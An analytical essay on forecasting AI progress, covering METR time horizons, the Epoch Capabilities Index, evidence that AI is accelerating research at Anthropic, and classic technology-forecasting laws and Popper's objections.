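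METR's estimate of a model's horizon usually has a margin of error of a factor of two in each direction. The logistic curve is at half the exponential at its inflection point, so a single model's horizon couldn't reliably distinguish the two curves until after that point. Several models together provide more information, but less than independent measurements would, because METR tests them on the same tasks and their errors are related.

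The problem is harder in practice because nobody knows the matching exponential in advance. Analysts have to fit an exponential to the available data, and a slower one can follow the logistic closely. From three doublings before the inflection point up to the point itself, an exponential with a 38% longer doubling time stays within about 11% of the logistic curve, a difference too small for any measurement of time horizons to detect.

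Two doublings after the inflection point, the exponential and logistic curves differ by a factor of five. At a doubling time of four months, that is only eight months later. This is why results from the models of 2026 could rule out a ceiling of a few hours. They can't rule out one of a few hundred hours, because a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits any exponential trend so far.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from early 2026, reached a similar conclusion without measuring errors in minutes. It treated METR's tasks like exam questions, estimating a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model. It then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon; two curves that could bend upwards; and one that levelled off. All four fitted about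 equally well but gave very different forecasts. On average, the straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the fastest-growing curve reached it in November 2027, while the curve that levelled off almost never reached it.

A member of METR's staff replied that the analysis had left out the models from before METR's newest suite, and guessed that the full record since 2019 would favour exponential or slightly faster growth. A new fit with all the models still didn't distinguish between the four shapes, but it showed a bend in the trend that none of these smooth curves captured well.

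A few similar results can easily look like a plateau, as the 80% horizon shows. According to tdo, it was 20 minutes for o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Someone who followed only this measure could reasonably have concluded at the end of 2025 that progress had nearly stopped. Less than three months later, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly an hour, though the larger suite and a correction to METR's method may account for some of the jump.

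A real bend in the chart could also come from the tasks. If tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, as Fithian found, steady improvement in ability would raise horizons quickly through that range and more slowly beyond it. That slowdown could look like the start of a plateau.

### How long a trend should last

A common reply to exponential forecasts is that every exponential eventually levels off. This is true of physical quantities, but it doesn't tell us when growth will level off. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another name for an S-shaped curve). His examples include United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly and wrongly predicted that the decline was about to slow. He gives "first place" among such mistakes to the paper by Ge and colleagues, because the next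 model released after their analysis was far above their curve.

Alexander accepts that progress can consist of successive S-shaped curves, as Ge and colleagues propose. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engines, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. An engineer who understood the engines and an economist who understood the incentives could have predicted that. Alexander advises forecasting from the causes of a trend where they are known.

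When nobody understands what causes a trend, Alexander recommends expecting it to last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law. Suppose a visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that one last erupted 10 minutes ago. Another eruption within the hour seems likely. If the last eruption had been 100,000 years ago, another within the hour would seem very unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive almost at the end of an enormous interval.

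The calculation assumes that the present is equally likely to be any point in the trend's lifetime. If the trend has lasted T years, the probability that it ends within the next t years is t / (T + t). This is 50% when t equals T, so the median forecast is that the trend lasts another T years. Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling to 2019, which makes T seven years. The median forecast is then another seven years, and the probability that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

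The same formula gives a 90% interval from about four months to 133 years, so the forecast is very weak. It also depends heavily on when the trend began, and the argument gives no basis for choosing a start date. As of May 2026, the chance of the trend ending within two years was 46% if it began at the start of 2024, when METR's horizons began to rise faster, but only about 12% if it began in 2012, when deep learning took off.

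The assumption behind the formula can fail too. For example, we know enough about human lifespans to rule out a 100-year-old living another 100 years. People may also notice a trend only once it has become large, so they may ask how long it will last when it is closer to its end than its beginning. And the law is about when a trend will change, and that change could be an acceleration.

The argument is still useful against someone who is confident that growth will soon plateau but can't say why. Alexander thinks such a person should either explain what will stop the growth or start from something like Lindy's law. Forecasters who know about chip production, the cost of data centres and the length of training runs are not in complete ignorance, and they should use that knowledge.

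*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. While that share is 1%, a developer can increase reinforcement learning tenfold by moving a small part of its existing compute. At 50%, moving compute can at most double it, and any further increase requires more total compute. The post therefore predicted a slower exponential rather than a plateau. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

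## Whether progress has sped up: the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's time horizons have grown faster since about 2024, but they come from a single set of mostly software tasks, which METR has changed over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 50 benchmarks, so it provides a second test of whether progress has sped up. It also rose faster once reasoning models arrived in 2024, and at Anthropic its growth seems to have sped up since late 2025. The cause matters for forecasting because a new training method may speed up progress once, while AI that helps with AI research could keep speeding it up.

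### How Epoch AI calculates the index

A single benchmark is useful only over a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI joins many benchmarks into a longer scale with item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who have taken different tests. The basic formula, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also applies to single mathematics questions, is

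p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

For the ECI, p is a model's expected score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The constant a, called the discrimination, sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

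Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, because neither is known beforehand. Suppose two models have each been tested on two benchmarks, and a is 1 throughout.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | not tested | 73% | 27% |

Model A is two units above benchmark 1 and level with benchmark 2, so benchmark 2 is two units harder. Model B is one unit above benchmark 2, so it is one unit more capable than model A and three units above benchmark 1. It should therefore score 95% on benchmark 1, even though it was never tested on it. Real scores never fit together this neatly, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI looks for the capability and difficulty values that come closest to reproducing all the scores at once.

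The predictions depend only on differences between C and D, so the zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Ge and colleagues judged their curves on the same points they had fitted them to. In April 2026, Epoch AI instead compared curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems.

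| Curve | What it means for progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant rate |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning models and others | A jump, a change of rate or both |
| A line with at most one bend | At most one change of rate, at a date the data determine |
| A line plus a logarithmic term | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Acceleration that depends on a fitted exponent |
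| Exponential | A rate that rises by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | A rate that becomes infinite on a particular date |

Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so the single straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The last five curves correspond to superexponential growth.

For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then added the next result, refitted the curves, and repeated this through the rest of the data. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster. The main conclusions were the same for all four versions of the data.

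Progress on three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Several of the steadily steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. The possible forecasts still differ greatly, because the two-line fit predicts a new constant pace and the hyperbolic curve predicts infinite capability on a specific date. The test was also much better suited to detecting acceleration than the sort of plateau that Ge and colleagues had proposed, because none of the five smooth curves could flatten.

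The split between reasoning models and others also doesn't identify the cause of any acceleration, because developers made several changes within a few months. They began to use more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and used more computing power for each answer.

The WeirdML index did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, conditions unlike those developers have recently trained for. But the index has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

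The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. WeirdML also tests programming, so if its result is right, progress may not have sped up on all the tasks that software can check.

### Whether capability has a natural scale

We can say that progress on a scale has become faster only if equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of what it measures. The Celsius scale meets this condition because warming from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase as warming from 30 to 40. Saying that one thing is twice as hot as another also requires a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has but the Celsius scale lacks.

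The ECI has no true zero. Epoch AI originally scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150 because the units changed. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions the same but make the yearly percentage growth tiny. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the ECI itself is growing exponentially.

A time horizon does have a true zero, and two hours is twice as long as one. But the horizon is closely related to the ECI, because METR's formula for success on a task can be rewritten as

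p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This formula has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon, h, as the capability and the logarithm of the human time, t, as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR fixes the difficulties by timing people, while Epoch AI estimates them from the models' scores. In practice, the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon rise closely together. If six ECI points went with one doubling of the horizon, for example, an ECI rising in a straight line by 15 points a year would show the same progress as a horizon growing exponentially by a factor of 5.7 a year.

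Hours may be a misleading unit of capability. METR's corrected time horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, this one version update would have added more capability than all previous progress in computing. On a logarithmic scale, the update added 1.3 doublings, which seems much more sensible.

The exponential rise in the horizon may partly reflect how the time people need grows with difficulty. As a task gets harder for someone, each step in difficulty tends to multiply the time they need rather than add a fixed amount. Someone can recall an answer from the multiplication table in a second, but might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem from a doctoral exam. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, then a steady gain in a model's ability produces an exponential rise in its horizon. Hours still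 matter to anyone who pays for labour by the hour, so the horizon may be a better guide to economic value than to intelligence.

The ECI's equal steps are no more natural. They depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and would change the distances between models. Without any such assumption, the data mostly show which models are better, but not by how much.

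This argument doesn't undermine the ranking of models or comparisons over the same stretch of a scale. If one company's models take two years to go from 130 to 150 and another's take one, the second company covered that range faster, however much capability the 20 points represent. The argument also does little to undermine a sharp change of slope within one measure, because changing the units smoothly can turn a straight line into a gentle curve but can't produce a sudden bend.

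An irregularity in the scale can, however, make progress appear to speed up. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks. Adding such tests to an index just as reasoning models arrive may overstate those models' general ability. METR's suite similarly shifts from single-action tasks to longer ones close to where its trend steepens. The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons is therefore weaker evidence for the 2024 speed-up than agreement between two unrelated measures would be.

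### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Epoch AI published its test before most of the models of 2026 were released. On 5 November, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on unreleased models' benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

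The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

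METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

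Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even this evidence may not be decisive, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

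Anthropic's own estimates were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described AI's effect on its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version of the document was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

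Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's figure, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

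It is less clear whether Anthropic's progress became steadily faster or jumped once. From the public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and otherwise rose at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks this is wrong because the unreleased models' scores keep rising faster than the old rate after the jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope. The later slope is then 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one, so the jump accounts for part of METR's 1.9. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, but adds that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise.

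Code output is another rough indicator. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) finds that coding agents alone would have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under several standard economic models. Others at METR disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

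### The research feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. A more capable model does more of researchers' work, this increases the total research effort, and the added effort leads to a more capable model. The loop can exist without producing superexponential growth, because each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas.

Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes partly from training compute and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods used to contribute two thirds, the figure is two and a half times. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and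 AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, doubling research output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also exhausts the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now lets each researcher do perhaps ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times, but these self-reports are weak confirmation. Cotra's estimate would be much lower if progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4 rather than about two.

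The same formula can show when growth becomes superexponential. Suppose that methods take six months to become twice as efficient, and that each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Suppose also that each doubling makes AI good enough to double the amount of research labour. The table shows what happens if computing power for experiments also doubles, and what happens if it stays fixed.

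| Doubling of efficiency | Computing power for experiments doubles too | Computing power for experiments stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.5 months | 6.4 months |
| Third | 3.4 months | 6.8 months |
| Fourth | 2.5 months | 7.2 months |

In the middle column, research output doubles each time, which more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The doubling time keeps shrinking, so the trend would have to break within two years. In the right-hand column, the AI is just as helpful, but output rises only by a factor of 1.41 each time, and progress slows. Real companies would probably fall in between, since better methods also make experiments cheaper.

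Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* expects this limit on experiments to slow progress, along with the time needed to train each new generation of models, which could be months. It still considers workarounds plausible, because more efficient methods can also shorten experiments and training runs.

Davidson argues that a doubling of speed without a compute bottleneck already rules out the most pessimistic views of the second stage. It doesn't rule out a later bottleneck, which he had always found more plausible. Many improvements may also work only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Extra researchers, human or artificial, would then achieve much less without larger training runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration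 over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

Figures from OpenAI raise some doubt. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI researchers' use of AI had grown roughly tenfold since July and their code output had also risen steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. OpenAI's models were close to Anthropic's in ability, so if METR was right, OpenAI should have had a similar speed-up. But the number of experiments would also level off if computing power were the bottleneck, and researchers might be choosing better experiments instead of running more, which a count wouldn't show.

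### One speed-up at each company

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts begun in 2024, proposes a simpler explanation in a reply to METR's report. The best ECI score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. This speed-up came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first and then held the lead for a while. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so it caught up and took the lead.

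nostalgebraist sees the rate of improvement double only once at each company, and suggests that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. If AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the industry's best scores to be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody attributes OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to coding agents, because that year's agents weren't good enough.

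The best available ECI score follows whichever company is ahead, so a change of leader can make the industry's trend steepen even if no company has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth rose towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increased.

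The difference in dates also makes it unlikely that the bends are only irregularities in the index. Such an irregularity would affect every company at about the same score, but Anthropic's models sped up about a year after OpenAI's, when scores were already much higher.

nostalgebraist's explanation fits the late start of Anthropic's speed-up and METR's view that other factors contributed to it. It has more trouble with METR's judgement that AI is the main reason for the pace now, but that judgement rests on evidence the public can't see. The explanations can also both be partly right, if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance then sustained it.

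The next year or so of scores should help show what caused the speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that gains from expanding reinforcement learning will fade once it takes up a large share of computing power. dprkay thinks that share may already be too high to double again. If Anthropic's progress falls back towards its old rate as those gains fade, reinforcement learning was probably the main cause. If progress keeps getting faster without faster growth in compute, the feedback loop becomes much more likely. Steady progress at the present rate would be weaker evidence either way, because by Cotra's reasoning even that would require more and more help from AI.

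A second speed-up at OpenAI would also count against nostalgebraist's view, since the company already had its gain from reasoning in 2024. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. Reinforcement learning can't explain that because it comes after pretraining. But gw attributes the faster fall to two years of delayed human research, and the ECI shows no matching speed-up. A clear rise in the slope of OpenAI's ECI scores that outlasted the effects of that backlog would be better evidence.

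The companies could provide the most direct evidence by publishing how much compute each stage of training takes and how much less compute their newer methods need to reach the same result. If Anthropic's pretraining methods began to improve much faster after its researchers got better AI agents, late adoption of reinforcement learning could not be the whole explanation. If the gains came almost entirely from spending more on reinforcement learning, nostalgebraist would probably be right. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them along with other evidence.

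## Whether a rate of improvement can be known in advance: other technologies

The public evidence doesn't yet show why progress at OpenAI and Anthropic has sped up, or whether the faster pace will last. Researchers have tested forecasts for dozens of other technologies, from transistors to beer. Their results suggest that people can know a rate of improvement in advance, but only within wide bounds, and provide a formula for how wide those bounds should be. Some people make the stronger claim that nobody can know the rate in advance, even in principle, because progress depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. That claim comes mainly from the philosopher Karl Popper.

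### Popper's argument

Popper summarised his argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the belief that social scientists can find laws or trends in history and use them to predict humanity's future. One of his main targets was Marx's prediction that capitalism must give way to socialism. The core of the argument has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
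2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step is the controversial one. Popper found it convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", but he also published a formal proof in 1982. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history*, the proof is meant to show that no scientist or calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results. *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* gives the example of general relativity. Someone who predicted the exact theory in 1901 would have needed to know Einstein's equations, and then the theory would not have been a future discovery.

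Popper's second argument distinguishes laws from trends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, astronomers can predict eclipses because they know the laws of motion and because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Its trends depend on conditions that may change, so a trend needs an explanation before anyone can rely on it. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's “Historicism”* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the trends of his day and could not foresee how much farming would improve.

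People now use both arguments against forecasts of AI. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* objects to extrapolating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because trends, unlike laws, come to an end. *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the strong claim about *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, and calls forecasting the creation of knowledge "impossible in principle". The post follows the physicist David Deutsch, who goes further than Popper's three steps by denying that anyone can know even the probabilities.

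### Discoveries and rates

The argument is strongest against predictions of what people will discover. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that even there it is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that nobody knows yet, then of course nobody knows them yet. Similarly, students can't know the answers to exam questions they don't know the answers to, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that the future will probably bring many surprises, but argues that logic alone can't establish how many there will be or which predictions they will prove wrong.

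Forecasting a rate also takes much less information than forecasting a discovery. Someone who predicts the price of solar panels in five years doesn't have to know which improvements will lower it, because many combinations of improvements would lead to the same price. Similarly, a life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. The forecaster only needs improvements to arrive with some statistical regularity. Whether they do is an empirical question that Popper's argument can't settle.

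The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues in *The problem of future knowledge* (2012) that we can't now know most of what people will discover. He also proposes a general law about the pace of discovery. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, his law is that knowledge grows with the logarithm of information, so exponential growth in information produces only linear growth in knowledge. The law may be wrong, but it doesn't contradict his other view, because it describes how fast knowledge grows and not what people will discover.

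Predicting the next important technology seems harder than extrapolating progress in an existing one. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine MIT Technology Review had done poorly at picking breakthrough technologies. The paper suggests paying more attention to components that have already improved rapidly for decades, such as computer chips.

Popper accepted that trends exist and can be useful to observe, and he allowed predictions of what will happen under specified conditions. But he argued that developments that depend on new knowledge cannot be predicted, and the price of a technology depends on new knowledge. A strict reading of his argument would therefore rule out price forecasts. If such forecasts have worked, and their errors have followed a predictable pattern, the strict reading is wrong about at least this kind of quantity.

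### Six laws of technological improvement

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected prices or costs for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. Each record covered between 10 and 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means they fitted each formula only to data from before a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next.

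| Law | What cost depends on | How well it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Total production so far | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | The same, one year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Production this year | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total production and production this year | Worse at long range |
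| Nordhaus | Time and total production | Dropped because of large, inconsistent errors |

"Moore's law" here means that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, whatever the technology. Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft and is usually interpreted to mean that manufacturers learn by making things. Nordhaus's formula combines the two. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, a typical sign that a formula is flexible enough to fit random variation in the data.

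Moore's and Wright's laws make nearly the same forecasts because production usually grows exponentially. If the cost of solar panels falls by 10% a year and total production doubles every three years, then cost falls by a constant 27% with each doubling of production, as Wright's law requires. In general, if cost falls as e^(−rt) and total production x grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to x^(−r/g).

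The two laws give different predictions once production stops growing at a steady rate. If total production of solar panels began to double every two years, Wright's law would predict that costs fall about 15% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such changes to determine which law is right. Their test also favored Wright's law somewhat, because the law predicts cost from production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. In later hindcasts, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that when one law produced a large error, the other usually produced an error of similar size in the same direction.

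Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to make the forecasts, so for most purposes knowing how erratic a technology's progress has been matters more than choosing the right law.

### How quickly forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, worked out how large the errors in a forecast from Moore's law should be. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a technology that falls behind its trend has no tendency to catch up. Fitting a straight line through all the data, by contrast, treats departures from the line as temporary.

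Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. A forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and projects it t years ahead. The error has two parts:

- **Future shocks.** There will be t of them, each with variance K². If they are independent, their total has variance K²t.
- **The estimated drift.** An average of m past changes has variance K²/m. Projecting it t years ahead multiplies the error by t, and so multiplies the variance by t², which gives K²t²/m.

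The first part comes from future shocks and the second from past ones, so they are independent and their variances add up to

K²(t + t²/m)

The formula works equally well for performance measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose K is 0.5 and the forecaster has five past changes. For one year ahead, the variance is 0.25 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.3. Its square root is 0.55, which gives a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.7. For five years ahead, the variance is 0.25 × (5 + 5) = 2.5, and the factor is about 4.9. In each case, about two thirds of outcomes should fall within that factor of the forecast in either direction.

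The table compares this example with two technologies from Farmer and Lafond's data, again using five past changes.

| Years ahead | Solar panels (K = 0.15) | Transistors (K = 0.24) | Example (K = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 4.9 times |
| 10 | 2.3 times | 3.7 times | 15 times |

Beyond m years ahead, uncertainty about the drift contributes more error than future shocks do. A longer record therefore helps, but even if the forecaster in the example knew the drift exactly, the five-year error would still be a factor of about 3.

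Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. Farmer and Lafond found that K is roughly 0.02 + 0.76r, where r is the average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost and K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. Milk had an r of 0.02 and a K of 0.02, while DNA sequencing had an r of 0.84 and a K of 0.83. They don't know why, but suggest that faster progress may require riskier investments or amplify fluctuations.

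By this relation, a K of 0.5 would be typical of a technology whose cost halves about every 13 months. Its expected improvement over five years is 24-fold. A forecaster can be confident that it will improve a great deal but can't predict precisely how much, because the range that contains about two thirds of outcomes runs from 5-fold to 115-fold.

### Testing the formula

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes. They divided each error by the estimated K so that they could combine results from erratic and steady technologies.

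Errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because the shocks weren't independent. If costs fell unusually fast in one year, they tended to do so in the next as well, so the shocks added up instead of partly cancelling. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well over the whole 20 years, both in size and in the proportion of large and small errors. In the example with a K of 0.5, their correction hardly affects the one-year error but raises the five-year error from a factor of 4.9 to about 7.5.

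Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of this correlation to match the errors, which partly guaranteed that the overall size would agree. Estimating it directly from the individual technologies gave a much lower value. Still, they adjusted only one number, and that would not have produced a good match at 20 different forecast ranges if the errors had grown in a quite different way. They acknowledge that most of the records are too short to tell whether the model is correct.

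The choice of technologies is a more serious limitation. The study excluded 13 that had shown no significant improvement over their whole records, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time would not have seen the whole record and might have included some of them. The results therefore describe how predictable a technology is if it keeps improving. People are asking about deep learning's growth rate because it has already grown so fast, so it has been selected in a similar way.

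Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to be a little too optimistic about how fast costs would fall. There were fewer forecasts that far ahead, but the bias is in the direction one would expect if some exponential trends were gradually levelling off.

Even with these limitations, the results are hard to reconcile with Deutsch's version of the strong claim. Forecasters could estimate the probability of a given solar panel price without knowing how engineers would improve the panels. Farmer and Lafond forecast that panels would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, with a 5% chance that they would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. But the rates came entirely from past data. In the late 1950s, solar power and nuclear power were both new, and no general law of progress would have predicted that solar panels would become more than 2,000 times cheaper by 2013 while nuclear electricity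 became two or three times more expensive.

### Moore's law as a forecast and a target

Moore's law is the most commonly cited evidence that exponential progress can be predictable, and it is an unusually favourable example. Transistors are easy to count, and Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of data on their price. The price fell by an average of 39% a year, halving about every 17 months.

Even so, Gordon Moore had to revise the rate in his own law. In 1965 he predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for the next ten years. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies the number by 1,024 and the second by 32.

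The chip industry also worked to make the forecast come true. From the 1990s until 2016, chip makers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps listing the technical problems they had to solve by particular dates to keep up the pace. A company that made lenses or chemicals for chip factories could plan its research around those dates and expect its customers and other suppliers to do the same.

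Publishing a forecast can also keep it from coming true. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's account of how capitalism would fail and change their practices to avoid a revolution. Malthus's forecast and predictions of planetary motion are poor comparisons for Moore's law in this respect, because the people who read Moore's forecast were the ones whose work it described.

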